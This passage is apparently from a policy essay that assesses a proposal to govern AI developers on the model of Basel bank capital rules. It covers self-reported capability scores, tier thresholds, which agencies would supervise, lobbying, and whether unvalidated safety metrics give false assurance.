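AI developers also interpret their own indicators. Anthropic decides whether its evidence about competitors is strong enough to require a delay, and OpenAI decides whether the risk landscape has changed. Mehta proposes an equivalent of the output floor, in which any trained evaluator could use a published table to score a model's autonomy and reach. The developer would report its own score next to the standard one, and outside auditors could penalise serious misreporting.

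Copying the 72.5% figure would work poorly for AI. In Mehta's worked example, a model scores about 6.4 × 10²⁵, and the strictest controls begin at 5 × 10²⁵. If that were the standard score and the coordinator adopted the 72.5% floor, the developer could report as little as 4.6 × 10²⁵ and avoid those controls. A bank's capital requirement changes smoothly with its score, so a modest understatement reduces the requirement only modestly. Under a system of tiers, the same understatement can remove a whole set of controls, so the standard score should decide the tier.

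Somebody also has to run the system. In the United States, Mehta suggests having the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and CAISI do the technical evaluation. Neither can compel developers to report incidents, and the government redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation in 2025. Mehta would give the role to the AI Office in the EU and to AISI in the UK. The EU is best placed because the European Commission can already fine providers of general-purpose models, but EU law largely doesn't cover the purely internal systems included in Mehta's proposal.

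International standards do not require a world regulator. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, and national supervisors apply them. But those supervisors could already inspect a bank's books and penalise it before the Committee wrote its standards, whereas AI has draft standards but few inspectors.

An official supervisor can also be lenient. *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the US proposal of March 2026 would reduce the largest banks' capital by 4.8%. An earlier plan would have raised some banks' requirements by as much as 20%, but the industry campaigned against it and won over many lawmakers. Supporters say the new rules match capital to risk more accurately. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported in December that the Federal Reserve expected to approve the final version by the end of the year.

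Mehta expects AI companies to lobby too, and recommends a waiting period before officials can join them, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical staff for the regulator to check companies' claims itself. He also considers the opposite danger, that a government might use the reporting system to spy on developers or force them to build in hidden access. His safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data and a requirement that legislators periodically renew the system. However, the renewal requirement could let a legislature that dislikes regulation end the system by doing nothing.

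### The charge of false assurance

Together, these differences support a more serious criticism than any one of them does alone. Mehta raises it himself through an imagined reviewer, who objects that his metrics are estimates built on other estimates, that AI changes too fast for the judgement that bank supervision relies on, and that the proposed US agency has little wish to enforce anything. Ratios and tiers would then seem rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking, and officials and the public might feel safer than they are.

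Financial risk assessments have given false assurance even under those conditions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress test shortly before the government had to rescue them. Their regulator had legal authority, audited accounts and decades of mortgage data.

Mehta replies that he borrows the function of the Basel rules, not their form. He says a pilot study would calibrate his metrics and could prove them wrong, and he does not claim they are reliable yet. This is a fair answer for a research project, but his proposal also uses the metrics to decide which restrictions apply to developers. A developer that met the requirement of 1,000 testing hours and a safety score of 0.75 would avoid some of those restrictions. His planned exercises would test how people respond, but they would not show that a model scoring 0.75 is safer than one scoring 0.62.

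To make the answer convincing, the coordinator would have to state before the pilot which results would lead it to abandon a metric. For instance, evaluators could score 20 models and then give a separate team a month to try to make each one behave dangerously. If the models with high safety scores failed as often as those with low scores, the coordinator would drop the metric.

Until a metric has passed a test like that, a developer could let it tighten safeguards but never loosen them. A misleading score could then cause needless delay, but it could not justify removing a protection. This conflicts with Mehta's political argument that rules survive longer if they sometimes relax, and developers would have less reason to support a pilot that could only add to their obligations. But they would have a strong reason to help validate the metrics, since that would be the only way to get any safeguards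 relaxed.
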